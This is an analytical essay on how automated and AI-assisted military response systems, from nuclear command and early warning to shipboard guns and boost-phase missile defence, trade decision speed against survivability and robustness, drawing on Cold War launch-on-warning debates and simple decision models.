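# Speed versus resilience in automated military response systems that use AI

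## What an automated military response system does, and what speed and resilience mean

An automated military response system combines sensors, software, communications and weapons to carry out some or all of the steps from detecting an attack to responding to it. The largest systems watch for nuclear missiles and connect a head of state to the nuclear forces. Smaller ones protect a warship, an airfield or a city from aircraft, missiles and drones. Armed forces have relied on automated systems since the early Cold War, because a missile can arrive before staff using telephones and maps have agreed on what it is. Many systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some now include artificial intelligence (AI), and militaries plan to add more.

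Designers want such a system to be fast and resilient. A resilient system keeps working, or fails safely, despite attack or error. Designers can often have both speed and resilience, but when they cannot, their choice affects whether a country responds too late to a real attack or responds to one that never happened.

### The chain from detection to response

Almost every automated military response system follows five steps in order: detect, assess, decide, transmit and act. A nuclear warning system and a ship's air defence system both do this, on very different scales.

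A state directs its nuclear forces through nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In the United States, NC3 consists of an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, divide it into personnel, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications, and describe the process roughly as follows. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars later detect the missile itself. Software compares the signals with preset thresholds and raises an alert, though in the United States it does so only when two independent kinds of sensor have detected a threat. Computers then calculate where each missile is heading and when it will land, while staff in command centres check whether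 the alert is genuine. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the president gives that order, software helps compose an authenticated message, and several separate links carry it to missile crews, bombers and submarines.

On a warship the whole chain, from sensor to operator to gun, is on board, so transmission takes almost no time. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves only within about 28 kilometres, because the curve of the earth hides it until then. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives about a minute and a half later, and at 700 metres per second it arrives in forty seconds. In that time the ship's combat system has to turn a radar echo into a track, and a person or a machine has to judge whether the track is hostile, pick a weapon and fire. The captain may face several missiles at once, and may have to decide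 again a minute later.

### Automation and AI

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person would otherwise do. AI is a narrower idea, and writers on nuclear weapons use the word loosely. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) applies it both to programs that follow written rules and to programs that learn from data, which fail in different ways. In a rule-based program, an engineer writes the condition ("if the heat signature exceeds this value, raise an alert"), and the same input always produces the same output. A machine-learning program derives its own pattern from examples, and it is hard to predict how it will behave when an input is unlike those examples. A language model is a machine-learning program trained on large amounts of text that can summarise a text, answer questions about it or extend it.

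Rule-based automation is old and covers much of the chain. Missile-warning systems use it to recognise a launch and work out the trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Saltini and colleagues also list programs that track the readiness of the nuclear forces, present the leadership with options and their consequences, and compose launch messages. Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred programs whose reasoning they could inspect and predict. Ships also use rules based on a track's speed, height and course. Some close-in guns, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, can search, track and fire on their own once the crew has switched them to automatic.

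Machine learning could be used at nearly every step. It could detect a launch in noisy sensor data, separate warheads from decoys, suggest courses of action, reorder a target list, or route messages around damaged links. Some machine learning is already used close to the warning system. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture.

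Experts disagree about whether newer kinds of AI have entered NC3 itself. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration is under way. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state even intends to put AI directly into NC3 or into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, seems to overstate the case about intentions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, told the Senate that AI was "central" to modernising NC3. Saltini and colleagues have weaker evidence about what is already in place, which they infer from official statements and from research agreements between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Much of NC3 is secret, and its boundaries are unclear because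 most of its components also serve conventional forces.

Language models are more likely to enter nuclear decision-making indirectly. An analyst might use one to summarise intelligence or scope a problem, and the output might then end up in a briefing on nuclear options with no label showing that a model wrote it. Shanahan considers this a more immediate risk than a machine with launch authority, which states can prohibit fairly easily.

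Systems differ in how much the machine does at the decision step. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. For example, a ship's crew is in the loop when it authorises every shot and on the loop when it watches a gun in automatic mode. A decision-support system only sorts information or recommends an action, and a person makes the choice. US policy, according to Cotton's testimony, is to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That policy does not specify how long the person has to think, or how much of what the person knows can come from the machine. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias.

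### Speed, and a budget of minutes

Speed can mean how long each step takes, such as a satellite reporting a launch or a crew decoding an order. It can also mean decision time, which is the minutes or seconds left to make a choice after detection, assessment and transmission. Faster machinery lengthens decision time. A commander who chooses sooner also speeds up the response, but gives the choice less thought.

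The standard worked example is a Soviet attack on Minuteman, the US intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that stands in underground silos. McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the US government, divides the problem into four intervals:

- the flight time of the attacking missiles;
- the delay before warning reaches the command centre;
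- the time the leadership needs to take in the warning and decide;
- the time to send and execute the order and for the missiles to fly clear.

The analysts could not put even rough bounds on the leadership's share, so they treated it as whatever the other three left over.

A Soviet ICBM needed about thirty minutes to reach the US missile silos. The first US early-warning radars, which entered service in the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' warning (National Security Archive, 2019). *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND Corporation study for the Air Force (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), estimated that Minuteman missiles could reach a safe altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That left about eight minutes to check the warning, reach the president and decide whether to launch. Satellites, which report a launch within about two minutes, increase this time to about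 twenty-one minutes.

| Attack and source of warning | Flight time (min) | Warning after launch (min) | From order to safety (min) | Left to assess and decide (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, early radars | 30 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| ICBM, satellites | 30 | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| ICBM, satellites, 1971 launch procedures | 30 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Submarine missile, 12-minute flight, satellites | 12 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
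| Submarine missile, 8-minute flight, satellites | 8 | 2 | 7 | none |

These are estimates from the 1970s, and the seven minutes is the least certain because Builder and colleagues were describing what modified launch procedures could achieve. Four years earlier, McDonnell Douglas had estimated four minutes to prepare and send the order, eleven for the launch crews to decode, verify and execute it, and almost three of powered flight, during which a nuclear explosion could still destroy the missile. At about eighteen minutes in total, the missiles could not have escaped on radar warning alone, even if the president had decided at once. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, disputed the eleven minutes and told the National Security Archive that launching took three at most. His figure reduces the total to about ten minutes, not far from RAND's estimate.

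A shorter missile flight cuts into decision time first, because the other delays barely change. Missiles from submarines off the US coast could reach the Minuteman fields in roughly eight to fourteen minutes. They were not accurate enough at the time to destroy the silos, but their warheads could explode high above the fields and keep the Minuteman missiles from flying out until the attacker's ICBMs arrived. Builder and colleagues wanted the president to have an assessment of the attack as well as a warning. They concluded that the assessment might be ready in time in an ICBM attack, but not in an attack by submarine missiles.

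Even a generous estimate of the time left for a decision assumes that the president can be reached. McDonnell Douglas warned that if a surprise attack struck Washington early, assembling the leadership and establishing who was in charge could take hours. Officials also disagreed about how much they could do in a given number of minutes. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. The National Security Archive, discussing a White House planning study from the same period, calls fifteen minutes hardly enough to assess the warning, make a decision and transmit the order.

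### Survivability and robustness

Resilience has two parts. Survivability is the ability of forces and command to function after an attack. Robustness is a system's ability to give correct results despite faults, unfamiliar inputs and human mistakes.

A system can be robust against false alarms without being able to survive an attack. McDonnell Douglas described the early-warning radars as highly robust, with an estimated one false alarm at most in seven years and none since becoming fully operational. The company was generally optimistic about false alarms, so the estimate deserves some caution. But Builder and colleagues pointed out that the warning and detection systems of the period were relatively vulnerable to a preliminary nuclear strike. The reverse case is the E-6B, a US Navy aircraft that can relay the president's orders after an enemy has destroyed the ground stations. It makes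 the command system more survivable but does not improve the warning behind an order, so it would also relay an order based on a false alarm.

Nuclear forces need to withstand attack and to avoid mistakes. Cortino and Murphy write in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that the forces can strike under any circumstances. That guarantee depends on command surviving the first attack, but a command system that survives can still launch a strike by mistake. On a ship, a second radar helps the crew keep fighting after the first is hit, but if both feed the same faulty identification software, both pictures will contain the same mistake.

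### When speed and resilience conflict

Many improvements serve both speed and resilience. A faster communications link with a separate backup shortens transmission time and is harder to cut. Warning satellites allowed more time for decisions and added a second kind of evidence, heat, to the radar data.

Speed and resilience conflict partly because they compete for money. In 1962 McNamara rejected an Air Force plan for early-warning satellites because he thought they cost too much and duplicated other systems, and that stronger silos had made early warning less important. He chose to pay for missiles that could withstand an attack rather than for earlier warning of one.

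The conflict is harder to resolve when information is unconfirmed. In the budget above, a president who acts on the satellite report alone has twenty-one minutes. Waiting for the early radars to confirm it can take up to thirteen of those minutes, leaving eight. Those minutes matter under launch on warning, the policy of firing before the first enemy warhead lands. Safeguards further down the chain also take time. The five launch centres in each Minuteman squadron could cancel one another's commands, and the eleven minutes in the 1971 study came from a deliberate rule that any crew that had not finished its checks had to do so. A launch therefore had to wait for the slowest crew. The Air Force had once allowed six minutes, but some crews could not finish in that time.

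Bombers largely avoided this problem. They could take off on warning without the president's approval, because a commander could still call them back. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, or an interceptor or burst of gunfire that leaves a ship forty seconds before impact.

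## The argument for responding faster

Officers, officials and strategists who want faster systems usually make four claims: some threats leave too little time for a person to judge them, the side that decides sooner gains an advantage, a country that holds back will fall behind as its opponents automate, and AI can shorten the chain from detection to response without making decisions worse. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Physics settles much of the question about time limits, but nobody has properly tested how AI affects the quality of decisions under attack.

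### Threats that leave no time for a person

The sea-skimming missile described earlier, flying at 700 metres per second, reaches a ship forty seconds after the radar first detects it. Suppose the ship's interceptors average 1,000 metres per second and the crew needs five seconds to see whether a shot has missed. If the crew fires ten seconds after detection, the first interceptor meets the missile about 12 kilometres out and, if that misses, a second can meet it at about 5 kilometres. If the crew fires fifteen seconds later, the first interceptor meets the missile at about 6 kilometres and the second at under 2, only about two seconds before the missile would hit the ship.

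Close-in guns like the Phalanx have even less time, because they are effective to roughly 1.5 kilometres, which the same missile crosses in about two seconds. Nobody can approve each burst in that time, so the crew decides beforehand whether to switch the gun to automatic.

The case for responding faster to hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, is less clear than their name suggests. Many glide tens of kilometres up, where radar can detect them from much further away than if they flew low. A glider at 30 kilometres crosses a ship's radar horizon more than 700 kilometres away, and at 1.7 kilometres per second it takes about seven minutes to arrive. A ground radar would detect an intercontinental glider, travelling at perhaps 5 kilometres per second, only about two and a half minutes before impact, compared with fifteen minutes for an ICBM on its high arc.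 These are simple horizon calculations, and a real radar may do worse. But satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider, so total warning time shrinks much less than radar warning time.

The tightest time limits apply to boost-phase interception, which means destroying a ballistic missile while its engines are still burning and before it can release decoys. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of orbiting interceptors for this purpose, as part of the missile defence programme now called Golden Dome. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives the timings for North Korean ICBMs. Sensors detect a solid-fuel missile about thirty seconds after launch and need another fifteen seconds of tracking to work out where to send an interceptor. For a slower liquid-fuel missile, the two steps take about sixty-five seconds in total.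 An orbiting interceptor has to hit the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 within about 165 seconds of launch, so it has about two minutes to reach the missile. The study assumes that the system would have to fire almost automatically.

A thirty-second pause for a decision would cut those two minutes to ninety seconds. Each interceptor could then reach a much smaller area, so the defence would need many more of them in orbit to have one close enough at any moment. The American Physical Society estimates the effect of the pause as follows.

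| Attack | Interceptors needed, no time to decide | Interceptors needed, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The estimates favour the defence because they assume that interceptors never fail, that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and that the defender does not try to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states.

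People cannot handle some threats one shot at a time. But better software would not help much in the boost phase, because thirty of the first forty-five seconds after launch pass before the missile is high enough for satellites to detect it reliably. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor that has proposed a swarm of small orbiting interceptors, appeared to argue that AI-assisted tracking would let them fire very early. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, doubts that this would be effective even if it is possible. Forty-five seconds after launch, the defence knows little about the missile's type or where it is going. An interceptor fired at that point needs extra fuel to correct its course, and the defence may waste it on a missile that threatens nobody. After seventy-five seconds, the missile has travelled about 70 kilometres and a solid-fuel first stage has burned out, so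 the defence can make a much better choice.

The attacker can also shorten the time available to respond. Wright cites Defense Department studies which found that designers could build long-range missiles whose engines burn out in less than a minute. An interceptor launched at forty-five seconds would be too late against such a missile, even if the decision to fire were immediate.

The shortage of time also results partly from the choice to intercept missiles during the boost phase. After that phase, warheads from North Korea would coast through space for twenty to thirty minutes, long enough for people to take part in the decision to intercept them. Planners want to strike earlier because decoys make interception in space so difficult, but a system that strikes during the boost phase has to fire almost at once.

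### The advantage of deciding sooner

Military writers often explain the value of speed with the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described. A side that completes the cycle faster acts on fresher information, while its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Suppose a mobile missile launcher fires and drives away after ten minutes. An opponent who needs fifteen minutes to find the launcher, approve a strike and carry it out will miss. If AI cuts that time to eight minutes, the strike can land before the launcher leaves.

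Annett (2026) takes the argument much further in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, thinks that fighting across land, sea, air, space and computer networks has become too fast for people to follow unaided. She expects the ability to make good decisions quickly to be decisive. AI can filter information, rank options and speed up commitment to a course of action, which leaves an opponent with fewer possible responses. She wants commanders to approve individual actions where the danger of escalation is high and to supervise the machine where tempo matters more, switching between the two as the situation changes.

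Annett also writes that this acceleration will "compress opportunities for political intervention". She presents this effect as part of the advantage over an adversary, but a government that speeds up its commitments also gives its own politicians less time to intervene.

In the launcher example, cutting the response from eight minutes to two gains nothing, because eight was already fast enough. It also removes six minutes in which somebody might notice that the vehicle is a decoy or a fuel lorry. Extra speed is valuable when it lets a force meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, and that deadline depends on the target, so faster is not always better.

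Speed can also hurt a side that turns out to be wrong or weaker. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz drew on security studies and military history to assess how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, deterrence and escalation, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his view that fighting at machine speed can let a country win faster but can also make it lose faster. A government that expects to lose within hours if it waits has a stronger reason to strike first, so a capability that helps in a war can make the crisis before it more dangerous.

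### Competing with opponents who automate

A government might accept all these objections and still feel that it has to automate. Automating looks better whatever its opponent does, because it brings an advantage if the opponent stays slow and avoids a defeat if the opponent automates. Both sides therefore automate, and end up with faster forces, no lead and less time to correct a mistake. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the choice that is best for itself and both do worse than if they had held back.

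The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, adopted the competitive argument in its AI strategy. In the memorandum, dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". He writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He directs the department to deploy the newest commercial models within thirty days of public release. He also lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

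Most of the strategy concerns how quickly the department adopts AI, not how quickly a system responds to an attack. A force can adopt a new model in thirty days and use it for slow, careful planning. Hurried adoption could even slow the response, because commanders who have not had time to learn where a model fails have good reason to check everything it produces. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, does deal directly with the chain described in the previous section. Through it, the department is developing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and striking a target. Hegseth gives no evidence in the unclassified text for ranking the danger of slowness above that of misaligned systems.

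The prisoner's dilemma also applies only if restraint puts a state at a disadvantage, which may not be true for some forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects governments to take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confidence they have in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government with that confidence can respond more slowly than its opponent without losing its deterrent, so it has less reason to automate than one that fears for its forces. Horowitz admits that there is only "nascent evidence, at best" about how militaries will bring AI into nuclear systems, so his prediction is based on the logic of deterrence, with few cases to test it. It is still more plausible than the idea that every nuclear state faces the same pressure to automate.

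If Horowitz is right, a country that seeks speed to win a competition can start that competition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records a discussion of China at a workshop of thirty nuclear and AI policy specialists in Washington in February 2025. Some experts suggested that China is enlarging its arsenal because it worries that its forces might not survive an attack. AI that helps the United States find China's mobile launchers would add to that worry and make automation more tempting. Participants also heard that China and the United States each assume the other is combining AI with its nuclear forces. Both governments may therefore be racing against what they assume the other is doing, and secrecy makes it hard for them to check.

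### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Many supporters of AI in nuclear command want machines to detect and analyse faster so that people can take longer to decide. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) made an early version of this argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They thought that more autonomous systems, properly used, could reduce accidents and "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis". They also warned that automation bias and the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation.

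TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several similar claims by US generals. General Cotton said in November 2024 that once a president had told him the goal, he would much rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told a conference in 2025 that speed was probably the most critical thing AI could offer. He imagined software choosing the fastest and safest route for sending a president's order to the forces.

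Cotton's example is about planning in a crisis that lasts for hours. The 1970s time budget for an attack on the Minuteman silos shows how much time AI might save when missiles are already in the air. Software cannot lengthen the attacking missile's flight or make American missiles climb faster. Satellites already report a launch within about two minutes, so even instant warning would raise the time left only from twenty-one minutes to twenty-three. Against a submarine missile with an eight-minute flight, instant warning would leave one minute instead of none.

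A larger saving would have to come from within the twenty-one minutes. If staff needed eight of those minutes to assess the attack and prepare options, and software cut that to two, the president would have nineteen minutes to think instead of thirteen. The eight and the two are invented for illustration, but the argument clearly has some merit for an ICBM attack. Faster software would help least in an attack by submarine-launched missiles, when leaders have the least time.

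The president may not actually get those six minutes. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI could shorten the time for a decision, because quick analysis encourages quick choices. For example, an adviser who has a recommendation after two minutes can press for an answer after three, and planners may schedule an earlier launch because the assessment takes less time. Unless a rule reserves the saved minutes for deliberation, people can use them to act sooner.

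The workshop report calls the assumption that AI will improve decision time "untested against alternative approaches". The participants knew of no official US method for comparing an AI system with a change of doctrine, a reorganisation or a simpler technical upgrade that might give a leader just as much time. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says missile defence also gives leaders time and options in a crisis, although the American Physical Society considers current US defences against ICBMs weak and likely to stay so for fifteen years. The workshop was a discussion among specialists, not an experiment, and it did not show that AI fails to give leaders more time. It received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. But a government proposing to put AI into nuclear command should be able to show how it compares with the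 alternatives.

Saved time is also less useful if a leader cannot check the machine's output. Neuman said a human had to be in the loop because, if the data going into an AI system were corrupt, there would be no way to tell whether its output was sound. But a person who sees only the output cannot tell either. To check the data properly, staff have to go back to the sensors, which uses up some of the time the software saved. The wording on a screen can also matter. In a paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal contrasted a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". A system could produce either from the same picture, and a president with five minutes left would probably react to them differently.

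Horowitz thinks the danger depends on how mature the technology is. Early on, people tend to believe that a new tool works better than it does, and they stop looking for its errors. Later, the tool may improve faster than its reputation, and people may then trust it too little. Overconfidence does little harm if a calculator splits a restaurant bill wrongly, but he points out that it could do serious harm if a program that identifies missile launches was trained on too little data. On this view, AI might eventually shorten some steps without making decisions worse, but still be dangerous until its users learn its limits. Those limits are hard to learn in nuclear warning because there are no real nuclear attacks to train or test on.

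### How far adoption has gone

Armed forces have so far applied AI mostly to the work that comes before a decision to fire. According to Scharre and Depp (2026), the Pentagon used it in recent operations in Iran, notably to support intelligence analysis and planning. They describe nuclear operations as "clearly taking a back seat" for the time being, although some work continues, such as using AI in cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

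Old equipment is one reason for the slow pace. Attendees at the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that much of the US system is too old to run newer AI. They saw this as an opportunity, because the government can still decide where AI belongs before it finishes modernising.

General-purpose models have spread much faster outside nuclear command. CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, runs GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, on protected networks. The Department of War wants all three million of its civilian and military personnel to have access to them. An officer who uses one to summarise a report shortens the chain slightly, and the summary could reach a nuclear briefing by the indirect route that worries Shanahan.

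The use of AI in Iran shows that commanders find it useful enough for a real operation. That use is weaker evidence that AI speeds up decisions without making them worse. Showing this would require comparing the speed and accuracy of the analysis with and without the software. An intelligence team also usually has hours or days to catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, but the crew of a ship under attack does not have that time.

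### Where speed is plainly needed

The automatic gun on a warship is the clearest case for automating a response to gain speed. It has about two seconds to stop a missile that could sink the ship, which is too little time for a person to act. It fires only at things that come close, to protect its own ship. If it shoots at a false track, it usually only wastes some ammunition, though a burst could still hit a friendly aircraft nearby. The crew can keep it out of automatic mode until they have reason to expect an attack. The same reasoning applies to other short-range defences against incoming rockets, shells and drones, as long as the area around them is reasonably clear.

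The case for responding faster weakens as a weapon's range grows, even if the weapon is only for defense. A ship's long-range missile can hit an aircraft that the crew has never seen, and crews have shot down airliners by mistake. At long range, the crew often has more time to decide, so a fast response is less necessary, and an error would do more harm.

Boost-phase interception is under the same time pressure as the ship's gun, but the consequences are much graver. The interceptor would fly hundreds of kilometres to destroy a rocket that might be a test or a satellite launch. Even a successful hit on an attacking missile could leave the warhead intact, and the American Physical Society warns that a live warhead falling short of its target could come down in China, Russia or Canada. A system that has to fire forty-five seconds after launch leaves nobody time to consider these risks, so a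 government would have to decide whether to accept them when it chooses whether to build the system and when to switch it on.

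## Launch on warning or forces that can survive an attack

A missile crew can wait for better evidence of an attack if its missiles will survive one, but has to hurry if it expects to lose them in twenty minutes. The American economist Thomas Schelling built his account of accidental nuclear war on this difference. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) describes two ways to keep a surprise attack from destroying a country's retaliatory force. The country can prevent the surprise by using radars and satellites to detect an attack early enough to launch its missiles and bombers. Or it can protect the force by burying missiles in hardened silos, moving them around, putting them in submarines or keeping bombers in the air.

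Warning and survivability are partial substitutes, because either one can leave an attacker facing retaliation, and they compete for money. Schelling was more concerned about how they conflict once an alarm sounds. A country that depends on warning must either fire and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk losing its force. He added that better sensors do not help if the person in charge is "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as fast as a computer. A country whose force can survive can also ride out the attack, absorbing it before deciding how to retaliate.

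### Why a force that can wait calms the opponent

Schelling wrote that decisions, not accidents, cause wars. A meteor on a radar screen can start a war only if somebody decides to fire, and that decision depends on what they fear will happen if they wait.

If an unexplained explosion occurs at a Soviet missile base during a crisis, Soviet leaders have to guess whether the Americans caused it and what the Americans expect the Soviet Union to do next. If American missiles would not survive a Soviet attack, the president has a strong reason to fire before one arrives. Soviet leaders know this, so they may fire first, even if they suspect that the explosion was an accident. If the United States protects its missiles, the president loses little by waiting. Soviet leaders then have less reason to expect a panicked American attack and can take some time to find out what happened.

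Missiles that are good at striking first but easy to destroy may deter a calm, planned attack, but in a crisis they give the opponent a reason to attack without waiting. Schelling thought deterrence had to make starting a war look like a bad choice even to a leader who saw it as insurance against a worse war that the other side was about to start.

Schelling also distinguished systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. Nuclear-armed bombers that fly around the clock may well have more accidents than bombers parked on a runway. But a surprise attack cannot destroy the ones in the air, so their commanders have less need to react to an ambiguous alarm. For the same reason, he was wary of disarmament that left each side with a few badly protected weapons. It would reduce the number of accidents but give each government more reason to act in haste after one.

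Schelling reasoned from incentives and offered no evidence about how frightened leaders behave. His argument also assumes that both sides know the force is secure, since a government that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable will hurry anyway.

### When launching looks better than waiting

A simple model shows how much survivability changes the decision. Let *p* be the president's estimate of the probability that a reported attack is real. Launching on a false alarm causes a loss of *F*, the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting through a real attack causes a loss of (1 − *s*)*V*, where *V* is the value of the force and *s* is the share that survives. The model assigns no loss to launching in response to a real attack or to waiting through a false alarm.

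The expected cost of launching is then (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of waiting is *p*(1 − *s*)*V*. Launching looks better only if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + (1 − *s*)*V*).

| Share of the force that survives | Threshold if F is a tenth of V | Threshold if F = V | Threshold if F is ten times V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

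If *F* equals *V* and only 10% of the force would survive an attack, the president should launch once an attack seems slightly more likely than not. If 95% would survive, he should be 95% sure before launching. Raising survival from 10% to 95% makes the odds of an attack that he should require eighteen times higher, whatever the values of *F* and *V*.

On an ordinary day *F* is probably much larger than *V*, because a mistaken launch would provoke a missile attack on the president's own cities. The threshold is then above 0.9 even for a vulnerable force. But in a severe crisis, leaders may come to believe war is inevitable. They would then expect a mistaken launch to destroy little that they would not lose anyway, so *F* shrinks. Survivability matters most in such a crisis, where it raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.67.

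The president's estimate of *p* depends on politics as well as on sensors. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, reported that the new US warning satellites might produce one false alarm a year, according to the National Security Archive. Suppose the satellites would never miss a real attack. If the president expects such an attack once in a century, only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and he should wait in every case in the table. If he thinks during a crisis that there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack that week, the probability that an alarm that week is real rises to about 0.85, even though the satellites are no more reliable than before. With *F* equal to *V*, he should then launch if only 10% of his force would survive an attack, but wait if 95% would.

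The model leaves out a good deal:

- It offers only a choice between launching now and riding out the attack, although a wait of five minutes may bring a second sensor report that settles the matter.
- It assumes that surviving weapons can still receive orders.
- It treats half a force as worth half as much. If a twentieth of the force could still destroy the attacker's cities, losing the rest matters less and the threshold should be higher.
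- It takes for granted that missiles launched in time do something useful when they land.
- It starts when the alarm sounds, so it ignores the effect of a launch policy on whether an attack happens at all.

American supporters of launch on warning mostly fought on the last of these points.

### The American dispute

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower on science, made an early case for launch on warning at a briefing in June 1959. He argued that once infrared sensors could detect Soviet missiles as they took off, the United States would have time to ready and fire its own missiles before Soviet warheads arrived.

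Other officials were less sure. According to a study for the National Security Council at about the same time, US doctrine was unlikely to allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the word of a warning system alone. Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, questioned why a planned NATO missile force needed to react instantly if it could survive an attack. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had stressed that the force must be able to survive, but he also wanted it ready to react within two to five minutes of a warning.

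Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General Bernard Schriever, who led the development of new Air Force weapons, had the same argument over a budget. Schriever wanted early-warning satellites, which McNamara rejected in 1962, and justified them partly by saying they would make launch on warning possible. A witness later recalled that McNamara was furious and said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure that enough survived.

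The story rests on one man's memory. McNamara's department was also not always so firm. In about 1967 his aide Alain Enthoven included "launch-on-warning tactics" among the things that gave the Soviet Union a great deal to worry about. The following year, planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might keep Minuteman missiles pinned in their silos, but also "politically unacceptable".

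Positions on launch on warning did not follow the usual split between hawks and doves. In 1969 some leading opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested it as another way to protect the Minuteman missiles. Nixon's White House wanted to rebut the idea as dangerous and irresponsible, and Lynn supplied evidence that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false.

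Harold Brown, a physicist and former Air Force secretary, argued in 1970 that an attack on the Minuteman silos would be "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition if Soviet planners thought the missiles might be launched before Soviet warheads landed. Brown thought deterrence required only the capability to do this, not necessarily a doctrine of using it. Carl Builder and his RAND colleagues reached a similar position in 1975. They wanted the Air Force to be able to launch under attack but advised against announcing it as policy, and they did not think the survival of the ICBMs was important enough to depend on a decision to launch under attack. The physicist Richard Garwin also saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence.

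On this view, the option deters by existing, and no president ever has to use it. But crews have to prepare to carry it out. Bruce Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. When crews have drilled one response that often, under a command system built around its timing, that response may become the easiest one for a president to choose. K. Wayne Smith, another National Security Council official, worried that during a crisis the posture could push either government into acting too early.

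Paul Nitze, a veteran official with hawkish views on the Soviet Union, considered launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. If the Minuteman missiles became vulnerable, he thought the United States could instead build a force able to strike first or move the missiles to sea. But he admitted that the vulnerability might force Washington into launch on warning anyway. Fred Iklé, who headed the US arms control agency, called the posture accident-prone at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, replied that command arrangements could ensure that nobody launched without presidential authority. Such arrangements guard against a rogue officer, but they did not answer Iklé's objection because a president who believed a false alarm could still order a launch.

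By 1978 Brown led the Defense Department, and its analysts accepted that a launch-under-attack option might deter an attack but rejected it as a substitute for fixing the missiles' vulnerability. They wrote that a president could decide in a few minutes to retaliate, but that policy should not require him to decide so quickly. Brown treated the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence. On 1 October 1979 a version using only Minuteman missiles entered the US nuclear war plan.

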